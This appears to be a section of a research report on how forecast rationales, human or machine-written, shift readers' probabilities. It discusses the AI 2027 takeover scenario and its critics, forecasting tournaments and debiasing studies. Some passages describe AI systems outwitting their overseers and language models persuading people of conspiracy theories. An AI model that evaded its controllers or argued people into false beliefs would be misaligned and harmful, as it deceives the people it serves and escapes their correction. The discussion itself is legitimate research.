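In a May 2026 study of household energy, Lukassen and colleagues tested machine-written explanations of forecasts on five tasks and found no improvement in accuracy on any. However, the readers were the same two language models that had written the explanations, not people.

In the second task, readers guessed the size of a forecast's error, as they had in the first (see the previous section), but some got an explanation that belonged to a different week. Readers chose the correct size 45% of the time with no explanation, 48% with the right one and 46% with the wrong one. Their confidence rose from 3.81 on a five-point scale with no explanation to 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues concluded from this that the presence of text mattered more than its content. That conclusion is a little too firm, because the rise with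 the wrong explanation just missed significance (p = 0.051).

In the third task, the readers predicted how a forecast would change if its inputs changed. They were right 58% of the time with explanations and 53% without. In the fourth, they learned from five worked examples before judging a new forecast. They were right 41% of the time when the examples included explanations and 36% when they didn't. Both differences could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

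The only clear effect on accuracy was a drop in the fifth task, the test with unusual data from the previous section. Lukassen and colleagues had altered the household's past electricity use so that it looked low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks, and they asked the readers which forecasts to trust.

| | Called reliable without an explanation | Called reliable with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
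| Sound forecasts | 95% | 98% |
| Forecasts from altered data | 70% | 85% |

The gap between people's trust in sound forecasts and their trust in unsound ones fell from 25 points to 13. They became worse at telling the two apart even though the explanations correctly described which inputs had produced each number. An explanation that describes the inputs correctly can therefore make a bad forecast look sensible if those inputs are wrong. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible to fluent text, but they haven't tested this.

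### The missing experiment

A direct test would give all participants the same probability of a future event, give half of them a machine-written rationale as well, and ask everyone for their own probability. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers since mid-2025, found no such experiment. The searches didn't cover medical databases, news or the rest of the web, so one may exist.

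Several recent experiments address part of this question. Marusich and colleagues compared predictions with and without explanations, but the predictions were yes-or-no answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people ChatGPT-5's answers to logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some people saw only the answer, some also saw a written explanation, and others saw the model's probability for each option. No group saw both the probabilities and an explanation. Also, a careful reader can work out the answer to a logic question, unlike the outcome of a future event.

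*Show me the evidence* (2026) is probably the closest study to this question. People judged factual claims with help from an AI system that gave a verdict and its level of certainty, and some also read a written explanation. The type of explanation had no effect on people's confidence or trust. Some participants said explanations helped them notice mistakes, particularly when the explanation didn't match the evidence. However, the system's level of certainty described how likely it was to be right about something already true or false, whereas a 30% forecast describes an event that hasn't happened and that no evidence can settle yet.

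Forecasting tournaments may already have useful data on readers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes forecasters who gave their own probabilities for questions, then rated 5,190 rationales by other forecasters on the same questions without seeing those forecasters' probabilities. After each rating, they could revise their own probabilities. Those revisions could show how far a rationale alone moves a well-informed reader, but people wrote the rationales, and the paper analyses the ratings, not the revisions.

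## Would machine-written rationales mislead decision-makers about AI risk?

They might, but no published experiment appears to have compared how officials or executives respond to a forecast of AI risk with and without a rationale, whether written by a person or a machine. AI risk here means the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems or human extinction. The nearest evidence comes from human-written scenarios and from a tournament in which well-informed forecasters tried to change one another's minds.

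### What is different about AI risk

An analyst can count how many troubled airlines stopped flying, but there are no past cases to show whether societies survive the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* even argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about AI.

Most of the features that make AI risk hard to forecast should also make a causal story influence readers more. But some of those features also make a story more useful, and the evidence for both effects comes from subjects other than AI risk.

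| Feature of AI risk | Why a story might sway readers more | When a story would inform them | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few comparable past cases | Readers have no base rate to hold on to | The reasons are nearly all there is to check | Students neglected starting frequencies even when they had them (Colombo and colleagues) |
| Long horizons | No forecaster has a record at this range, so a good explanation may stand in for one | The story names early signs that readers can watch for | Explanations raised confidence more when a novice gave them than when an expert did (Tešić and Hahn) |
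| Little feedback | Readers never learn which stories misled them | Hardly ever | None; people in Marusich and colleagues' experiment got feedback after every answer |
| Several routes to one outcome | One vivid route hides the rest | The forecaster had overlooked the route | Mechanics overlooked the branches missing from a diagram of car faults |
| Writers with a stake | The writer would have argued the same case whatever the facts | The story contains facts that readers can confirm | People discounted weak evidence when they knew the speaker's motive (Barnett and colleagues) |

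Questions about human extinction have no base rate, which may matter more for the language model writing the forecast than for the reader. In OptimismBench, language models stopped contradicting themselves once the question included the relevant base rate.

Conflicts of interest are a particular problem in writing about AI risk. AI companies raise money on the belief that powerful AI is close, and campaigners want governments to act. AI companies also train the language models that write these rationales. There seems to be no evidence that this slants the text in either direction, but a reader who wanted to correct for the company's motive wouldn't know which way to adjust.

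### A story about 2027

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. China steals the leading American model, both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The story has two endings, a "race" ending in which AI wipes out humanity and a "slowdown" ending in which people keep control.

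AI 2027 describes its goal as predictive accuracy and its story as one of many possible futures, "not a recommendation or exhortation." Its authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again.

They also say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. If so, the race ending resembles the work of the reporter in the first section, who would have written something else had the facts been different. But they added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so being able to write it is little evidence that it will happen.

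In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. He hoped the story would either make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or get people to say specifically why they disagreed. The first hope comes close to describing the explanation effect. The authors expected the detail to help persuade readers, though that doesn't make the story manipulative, since they thought the timeline was plausible.

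The year in the title was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year. His median was the date by which he thought the chance was 50%, and the two can be years apart. Suppose someone gives AI's arrival a 10% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and a story set in 2027 has an 80% chance of having the wrong year. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. Alexander said they kept 2027 because it was still the mode and "because it would be annoying to change".

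Since then the dates have moved both earlier and later. The table gives each man's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It follows *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded.

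| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so an official deciding whether to slow it down shouldn't read them as predictions of what will happen.

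The same update puts real progress at about 70–90% of the story's speed. That is a good result for such a specific forecast, though the authors assessed it themselves and the figure depends on which measures they include. They count the passage on China in mid-2026 as more of a miss. Expressing progress as a share of the story's speed could narrow a reader's view, because it suggests the world is on the same path and merely behind schedule. Kokotajlo does say that one must first check whether events have gone in a different direction altogether.

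The table also offers a rough check on whether the writers persuaded themselves. Kokotajlo's median moved later while he was writing about 2027 and for nine months afterwards, which a strong and lasting explanation effect would not produce. Lifland's moved earlier by seven years during the writing. He attributes this partly to the group's forecasting model and partly, he thinks, to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. The table can't show what either man would have believed if he had never worked on the story.

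### Does the detail do the persuading?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the story relies on narrative technique rather than forecasting. He points out that it includes no probability estimates for other scenarios. He also notes that where a reader might ask how engineers built the next system, the scene moves to the President's advisers, who have already seen it in a briefing, and describes their reaction instead of explaining how it was built. He compares the result to the vivid descriptions Tversky and Kahneman studied, which seem more probable than they are.

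A story can also mislead through what it leaves out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Wars, tariffs and scandals can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. If the chance of a serious interruption is 5% in any month, the most likely outcome each month is no interruption, but the chance of going 30 months without one is only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Someone who always picks the most likely next step will therefore write a story in which AI develops too quickly.

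In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Lunt (2025) objected to the 193 pages of supporting research. He traced the source of one figure, the time human researchers would need to get from an AI that codes better than the best human to one that does all AI research better. The research listed four possibilities: zero years (15%), two years (25%) and two separate cases of five years (30% each). Lunt could find little behind these numbers except intuition, and compared them to professing great uncertainty about the date of your death and then predicting it to the second.

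Lifland replied that the forecasts did involve a lot of guesswork, but he thought they were still among the best available and that people have to base their expectations on something. He conceded that the forecasts should have carried a stronger disclaimer, and said the team hadn't expected so many readers. Kokotajlo pointed out that they had moved their note about dates to a footnote on the title. Lunt thought the footnote was easy to miss, and didn't think more disclaimers would help anyway, because they would conflict with how precise the document looks.

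An experimenter could test that last claim by giving people the scenario with and without its graphs and research pages and asking them for a probability. Until someone does, the evidence is thin. The share-price experiment by Gönül and colleagues counts a little against Lunt, but its longest explanations were only five lines long.

Newspaper coverage is some evidence of what readers took away. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had implied the authors were confident about 2027, then reported a delay by comparing the old mode with new medians. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* makes the same comparison, between 2027 and the early 2030s, for AI that codes autonomously. These journalists seem to have remembered a date and forgotten the probability attached to it. But headlines need a date, and the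 authors admit that they hadn't displayed their medians very prominently.

Detail also makes a forecast easier to check. People could work out that the world was moving at 70–90% of the predicted speed, which they couldn't have done with a vague warning. Lunt could find the four guesses only because the authors had published them.

### Eight unlikely steps

People who distrust a story can underestimate the risk it describes. Marcus supposed that the dark ending needed eight things to happen. He gave each a 5% chance, which he thought generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The product is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, so he concluded that the chance of this ending within a decade was indistinguishable from zero.

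The answer depends enormously on the number one starts with:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000000004% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Marcus's figure depends just as much on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. If it does, each of the eight steps is 90% likely, and if it doesn't, each is about 0.5% likely. Each step still has about a 5% chance overall, as Marcus assumed, but the chance of all eight is now about 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or 2%, which is more than 500 million times his figure. The steps in *AI 2027* are connected in this way because each system in the story helps to build the next.

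Yudkowsky called this error the Multiple-Stage Fallacy, and it also involves overlooking other routes to the same outcome. Marcus writes that the entire scenario fails if any single step does. He is right about that sequence of events, but the danger could remain. If the company in the story never invents a new kind of memory for its models, it might reach the same capabilities some other way, and a government that wants to prevent a catastrophe has to worry about every route.

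Having many routes to disaster doesn't always make disaster likely, because the routes may share a required step. Ten routes may all require AI that can outwit the people who run it. If the chance of that were 1%, the combined probability of the ten routes could not exceed 1%. An official reading a rationale would therefore do better to focus on the steps that all the routes share than on details such as whether spies would steal the model in January or June.

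### Stories in which things go well

The points above about frightening stories also apply to reassuring ones. A rationale might explain that companies will test their models, regulators will step in when the tests find problems, and engineers will fix them in time. It reads smoothly, but if each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three happen is about 51%. Safety could also come about in other ways, so 51% isn't the overall chance of safety, just as Marcus's figure isn't the overall chance of disaster.

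The essay *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* describes a stalemate between people who imagine specific bad futures and people who imagine specific good ones, because each side can easily refute the other's scenarios. Its author would rather ask what share of all possible scenarios end well, but admits this is much harder to think about. The good endings it lists are demanding, such as one in which the major powers agree never to build dangerously advanced AI and inspectors monitor every significant datacentre.

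*Why did you pick this setup?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the book's story of an AI called Sable on different grounds. It argues that any guess about the exact path will probably be wrong, but that faults in one story don't matter much because all the paths lead to the same outcome. It invites doubters to write an equally detailed story that ends well, and predicts that they will have to make it unrealistically easy to give an AI the goals its makers intend. If all paths did converge, this would be a good reply to someone who multiplies the probabilities of eight steps. But whether they converge is in dispute, and a single story can't settle it.

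When a forecast is low, the influence of a reassuring story may be harder to notice. Suppose the forecast is a 3% chance of catastrophe. A reader may well ask why a frightening story doesn't match that number, but a reassuring story fits it. If the reader then treats the reassuring story as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half, their estimate falls to about 1.5%. The drop is only about 1.5 percentage points, but it halves their estimate of the expected harm.

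Stories can also test a plan. AI Futures Project argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they improve the world. The group's next large scenario recommends a policy instead of predicting events. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power more widely.

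This use of stories depends on the writer getting stuck, which rarely happens to a language model. An official who asks a model for a scenario in which a weak policy succeeds will probably get a fluent one, with no warning that the policy is weak.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best evidence on how far written argument moves people who already know the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then worked in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged the two kinds of group, and participants debated and forecast again.

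*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers' recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, had asked for explanations that would move others "in the right direction".

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The specialists began more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and remained so.

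This suggests that a good rationale about AI risk doesn't sway everyone who reads it. Unlike in most of the experiments in this report, participants gave real probabilities and read real arguments. But people, not machines, wrote those arguments, and everyone read stories on both sides, whose effects may have cancelled out. Participants had also made their own forecasts before they read anyone else's, and in the football experiments, forming an impression beforehand made people harder to sway. A minister with settled opinions about AI may resemble these forecasters, but one who is new to the subject probably doesn't.

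The tournament also had no group that saw the other side's numbers without the reasons, so it can't show what the rationales added. Leaving a forecast unchanged isn't always a sign of good judgement, either. If each side had thought the other was as well informed as itself, both should have moved part of the way toward the other's forecast.

### When resisting was the mistake

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved. MATH contains math competition problems, MMLU exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY questions about long texts.

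| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters' were lower. Resisting the specialists' arguments made the superforecasters' forecasts worse here. If they had moved from 2.3% to the specialists' 8.6% on the Olympiad question, their Brier score on it would have improved from 0.95 to 0.84.

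Four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, since a fast year for language models would raise all four results together. On climate technology, moving towards the specialists' forecasts would have been a mistake. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and specialists expected 0.60 million. Specialists told a story of fast progress in both fields, but it brought them closer to the truth only on language models.

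Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-run risk, so officials can't use the scores to tell which side is right about extinction.

### Officials and small probabilities

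Some decision-makers do encounter stories about AI risk. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project lists testimony that Kokotajlo gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Neither example shows that anyone's estimate of the risk changed.

There is even less on record about machine-written forecasts. There seems to be no public case of a government or company basing a decision on a language model's forecast of AI risk, though such advice could easily be confidential. Bright Line Watch publishes machine-written rationales, but it covers American democracy.

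There also seems to be no research on how officials read a bare probability of AI catastrophe. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warned policymakers against anchoring on specific or emotionally fraught scenarios and against rounding off probabilities. This advice is sensible, but it did not come from an experiment. Researchers have tested other professionals, such as forecasters in Istanbul and the staff of MIT Solve, but on different tasks.

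Rounding matters more for AI risk than for the airline, because the probabilities are small and the losses large. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 4%, so an official who accepts a forecast of 3% should turn it down. If the same official reads a frightening rationale and treats it as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the estimate rises to 5.8% and the safeguard seems worth buying. This error reverses the decision, but when the true chance is 3%, it adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score, so a test of accuracy would hardly detect it.

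If the safeguard cost only $500 million, it would be worth buying whenever the risk was above 2%. An official who rounded 3% down to "it won't happen" would wrongly refuse it, and a story that made the danger feel real would help.

All of this assumes the 3% forecast is sound. But both people and machines have often made forecasts of AI progress that were too low. An official who doubles such a forecast after reading a frightening story might therefore be more accurate, even though the story contained nothing the forecaster had missed.

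## Does adding the opposing story correct the effect?

Adding an opposing story usually corrects the effect when people write it themselves and find it plausible. Giving them one works less reliably, and in one experiment a pair of opposing stories made forecasts worse. Giving both sides equal space could also move readers' estimates away from a good forecast, especially one close to 0% or 100%.

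### Arguing against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 68 people answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that their answer was right. They answered ten questions normally, then ten more for which they first listed every reason they could find for and against both options.

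On the normal questions, people gave their answers an average probability of 72% and were right 63% of the time. After listing reasons, they gave 70% and were right 67% of the time, so their overconfidence shrank from 9 points to 3. Their Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209, a large gain considering that someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, people wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Koriat and colleagues measured miscalibration as the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. It fell from 0.015 to 0.009 for people who wrote only a reason against, and by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, for people who wrote one of each, but only the first improvement was significant. A further 44 people who wrote a reason for each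 option before choosing didn't improve.

When people wrote one reason for and one reason against, the second often did little more than qualify the first. A rationale has the same weakness if it describes an airline's collapse for three paragraphs and mentions only at the end that the lender may still be patient.

People can also write down objections without weighing them. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. The exercise seems to have lowered people's confidence regardless of how strong their objections were.

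*Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories* (Anderson, 1982) applied the idea to the explanation effect itself. People who had explained one outcome then explained the opposite one, a technique psychologists call counter-explanation. According to Hirt and Markman, this reduced the effect, as did explaining both outcomes before seeing any evidence.

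Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984, *Considering the opposite*) ran two experiments with 150 participants on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some people to consider the opposite and gave others materials that brought the opposite to mind. Both methods reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The materials are closer to a printed counter-story than anything Anderson or Koriat and colleagues used, although neither experiment involved a forecast.

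### Why a second explanation helps

Hirt and Markman wanted to know how counter-explanations work, and compared three possibilities:

- People average the two outcomes they have explained.
- People get confused and choose the middle of the scale.
- People realise that the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, and start to consider other outcomes, including ones nobody asked them to explain.

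If the two explanations are opposites, all three theories could predict an answer near the middle. Hirt and Markman therefore used questions with more than two possible answers. In their firefighter experiment, some students explained two of the three claims about risk-taking. The table compares these students' average beliefs with what the first two theories predict. The averages in the second column come from students who explained only one claim.

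| Claims explained | If students averaged | If students chose the middle | Actual belief, in the two possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers do worse; no relationship | 7.0 | 7 | 8.2 and 8.5 |
| Risk-takers do worse; risk-takers do better | 8.0 | 7 | 8.9 and 8.7 |
| No relationship; risk-takers do better | 9.1 | 7 | 8.6 and 8.4 |

Every group ended up close to the 8.2 for students who had explained nothing. The first and third pairs hardly differed, though averaging should have put them about two points apart, a gap as big as the effect of explaining one claim. The students weren't just choosing the middle, because their answers were significantly above 7, they were as confident as everyone else, and they hedged in 27% of their written reasons, compared with 23% among students who had explained one claim.

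These students' reasons also support the third possibility. On average, they mentioned 1.58 possible relationships, about as many as the control group and more than students who had explained one claim. These students were just as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had.

In the football experiment, some students explained two wins by the same team, one narrow and one convincing. When both wins were Medway's, 69% of the facts they recalled in favour of either team favoured Medway, compared with 62% in the control group. But their forecasts favoured Medway much less than those of students who had explained a single convincing win (0.10 against 0.40, in standard deviations). So a second explanation can help even if it doesn't oppose the first and the reasons people remember are still one-sided.

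Hirt and Markman's conclusion that the second explanation completely removed the effect of the first is a little too strong for the football results. The control group scored −0.17, slightly in Norwood's favour, and all six combinations of explanations scored higher, between −0.01 and 0.10. Even students who had explained two Norwood wins were less favourable to Norwood than students who had explained nothing. None of these differences was significant alone, but the pattern is what one would expect if explaining twice left people feeling the match could go either way. The published scores are standardised, so they don't show whether the answers clustered around the middle of the scale.

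### Seven baseball teams

The third experiment is closer to real forecasting. In May and June 1993, 115 people who followed baseball read about the seven teams in one division of the National League. All but the control group explained how the Montreal Expos could finish first, and most of them then explained how another team could. Everyone estimated the percentage chance that the Expos would finish first and predicted the final order of the teams.

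| Wins explained | Chance given to the Expos | Confidence (up to 13) | Average place predicted for the Phillies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Expos only | 69% | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 9.2 | 3.3 |

Explaining an Expos win raised the estimate by 23 points, and explaining a second plausible winner removed most or all of the increase. But explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, made no significant difference.

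Hirt and Markman think that someone who manages to explain a second outcome sees that the first isn't inevitable. But they think someone who can't make a good case for the Marlins concludes that the alternatives are weak. In Koehler's theory, that person keeps assuming that the Expos will win. The results fit this explanation, because people who thought the second team was less likely to win tended to give the Expos a higher chance (a correlation of 0.43).

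The best evidence that people consider further outcomes comes from how they rated the Phillies, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. People who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs hardly changed their view of that team, but they rated the Phillies higher. The result for people who chose which team's win to explain is weaker evidence, because eight of them chose the Phillies.

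Each group had only about 19 people. The second explanation brought people back to the control group's estimate, which may have been much too high. The control group expected the Phillies to finish slightly ahead of the Expos. If each of those two teams had a 46% chance, the other five would have to share the remaining 8%. The second explanation seems to have removed the increase from the first without stopping people from overrating the one team the question named.

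### Pairs of scenarios

In most of these experiments, people wrote the second explanation themselves. Someone reading a forecast that comes with a case for each side doesn't write either one, and the closest test of that situation had a discouraging result.

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) showed 68 business students graphs of 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets. One group saw only the graphs. Two other groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in mild or strong language. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and an attractive price, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. The demand figures were artificial and varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast.

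| | Average error of the forecast | Expected total sales from the production plan |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 17 units | 665 units |
| Mild pair of scenarios | 24 units | 628 units |
| Strong pair of scenarios | 23 units | 643 units |

The production plans had a limit of 750 units. Making 125 units of each product would have given expected sales of 696 units, better than the average plan in any group. Nearly all the students greatly underestimated how much demand varied, with or without scenarios.

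Goodwin and colleagues traced the larger errors to the last week on the graph. People tend to see a random rise as the start of a trend, and the scenarios made this worse. For the steadier products, a final week 10 units above average raised forecasts by about 11 units without scenarios and 15 with them. The students seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest figure and dismissed the other. They still rated the scenarios about 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness.

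The students had no way of knowing that the supplier dispute was irrelevant to the sales figures, but they had one story on each side, and a random movement in the last week was no reason to prefer either. Someone reading a two-sided rationale about an airline might likewise favor the negative story after seeing a bad headline that morning. However, the experiment had no group with a single scenario, so it shows that two stories were worse than none, but not whether two were better than one.

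A second 2019 paper, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues), did compare one story with two. Participants forecast product demand and a stock index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Those who had also read the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the one they were assuming, and were more confident in them, even though reading about a different possible future shouldn't affect such a forecast.

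Reading both stories can distort a reader's conditional forecasts without changing the overall forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in three that the airline's lender will refuse to renew the loan. The reader puts the chance of failure at 60% if the lender refuses and 15% if it renews, which makes 30% overall. If reading both stories moves these figures to 70% and 10%, the overall forecast is still 30%. An experimenter who asked only for the overall forecast would miss the distortion, but the reader would overreact once the lender decided.

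### When alternatives are hard to find

Asking people for more alternatives can backfire. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won and then listed two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated the probability they would have given to the winner if they hadn't known the result.

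| What students knew and did | Probability of the reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Didn't know who had won | 48% |
| Knew, and listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew, and listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew, and tried to list ten | 68% |

Trying to list ten alternatives made the hindsight bias twice as large. The students found it hard, and Sanna and colleagues think they took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, listing ten alternatives also backfired. Listing two didn't clearly help, since the drop from 58% to 54% could easily be chance.

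Later work supports the idea that the feeling of difficulty is responsible. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, unless people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that contracting the brow muscles while thinking about alternatives also made the known outcome seem more likely, presumably because frowning feels like effort. That result is surprising enough to need replication.

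The difficulty can also have the opposite effect. In *Belief Perseverance*, people learned of an outcome and later heard that the report was false. Those who had listed many reasons for the reported outcome thought it less likely than those who had listed only a few. By the same logic, asking someone for ten ways an airline could fail might leave them less worried than asking for two.

These experiments were about events that had already happened, and people had to think of the alternatives themselves. This kind of backfire seems unlikely when a language model writes the alternatives, because it can list ten ways for the airline to survive without any effort from the reader.

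### Writing the alternative or reading it

People hold on to explanations they have written more firmly than to ones they have read. In three experiments in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting* (Davies, 1997), people either wrote an explanation for an outcome or read one. After learning that the evidence for the outcome was false, the writers still believed in the outcome more than the readers did, even when the ready-made explanations were judged better than the writers' own. The writers also came up with fewer reasons against the outcome. When people weren't told the evidence was false, writers and readers didn't differ in this way.

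An opposing story may help someone who has only read the first story more than it helps the person who wrote it. An analyst who has spent a week explaining how the airline will collapse probably won't change their mind after reading a page about how it might survive. Writing that page themselves would probably help more.

Language models make it easy to supply both sides. In an early test, 80 online workers checked factual claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). People relied too much on wrong explanations. This over-reliance fell when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but people did no better than with the search engine. Today's models are much stronger, so the error rates are out of date, but the comparison between one-sided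 and two-sided explanations would be worth repeating.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) partly follows up on this work with a fact-checking study, apparently the same one reported in *Show me the evidence*. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. People often used the evidence to spot misleading explanations, so readers may need sources to check more than a second fluent argument. However, the study compared two types of explanation and did not compare presenting one side with presenting both.

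Presenting the opposing case afterwards can also undo the effect of a one-sided case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. Models that argued for the theory raised people's belief in it, and later corrections reversed this. Those corrections were true, though. With a 30% forecast, the stories of failure and survival could both be accurate, so a reader would be wrong to discard either.

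### Forecasts near 0% or 100%

In the experiment by Koriat and colleagues, listing reasons helped people partly because they then reported 100% confidence less often and 50% confidence more often. This was an improvement because they had been overconfident. The same shift would be an error for someone reading a calibrated 95% forecast.

Whether equal space causes such a shift depends on whether a story multiplies the support for its side or adds a fixed amount. In support theory, a probability is one side's share of the total support, so a 5% forecast of failure could correspond to a support of 5 for failure and 95 for survival. If a story on each side doubles that side's support, the figures become 10 and 190, and the reader's estimate stays at 5%. But if two stories of equal length each add 20, the figures become 25 and 115, and the estimate rises to about 18%.

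The next table uses this second assumption. The amount of 20 is invented.

| Forecast of failure | After a story of failure alone | After equal stories on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 18% |
| 30% | 42% | 36% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 95% | 96% | 82% |

Adding the opposing story corrects the whole error when the forecast is 50%, about half of it at 30%, and hardly any at 5%. At 95%, the opposing story does far more harm than the original story, which had little room to raise the estimate. If 95% is right, lowering the estimate to 82% makes the reader's expected Brier score about a third worse.

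No experiment here has tested which assumption is closer to the truth for forecasts. The ratings that Palta and colleagues collected partly fit the second. When GPT-4o argued both sides, ratings fell for well-founded answers but didn't rise for doubtful ones, as they should have under that assumption.

The Marlins suggest that people have some protection when they write the opposing story themselves, because an outcome with a 5% chance is usually hard to argue for. When a language model writes both stories and they are equally polished, the question may seem much more open than it is.

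On the same assumption, equal stories would raise a 3% forecast of AI catastrophe to 16%. The $1 billion safeguard in the previous section became worth buying at 4%, so the error could lead someone to buy it when the forecast doesn't justify it.

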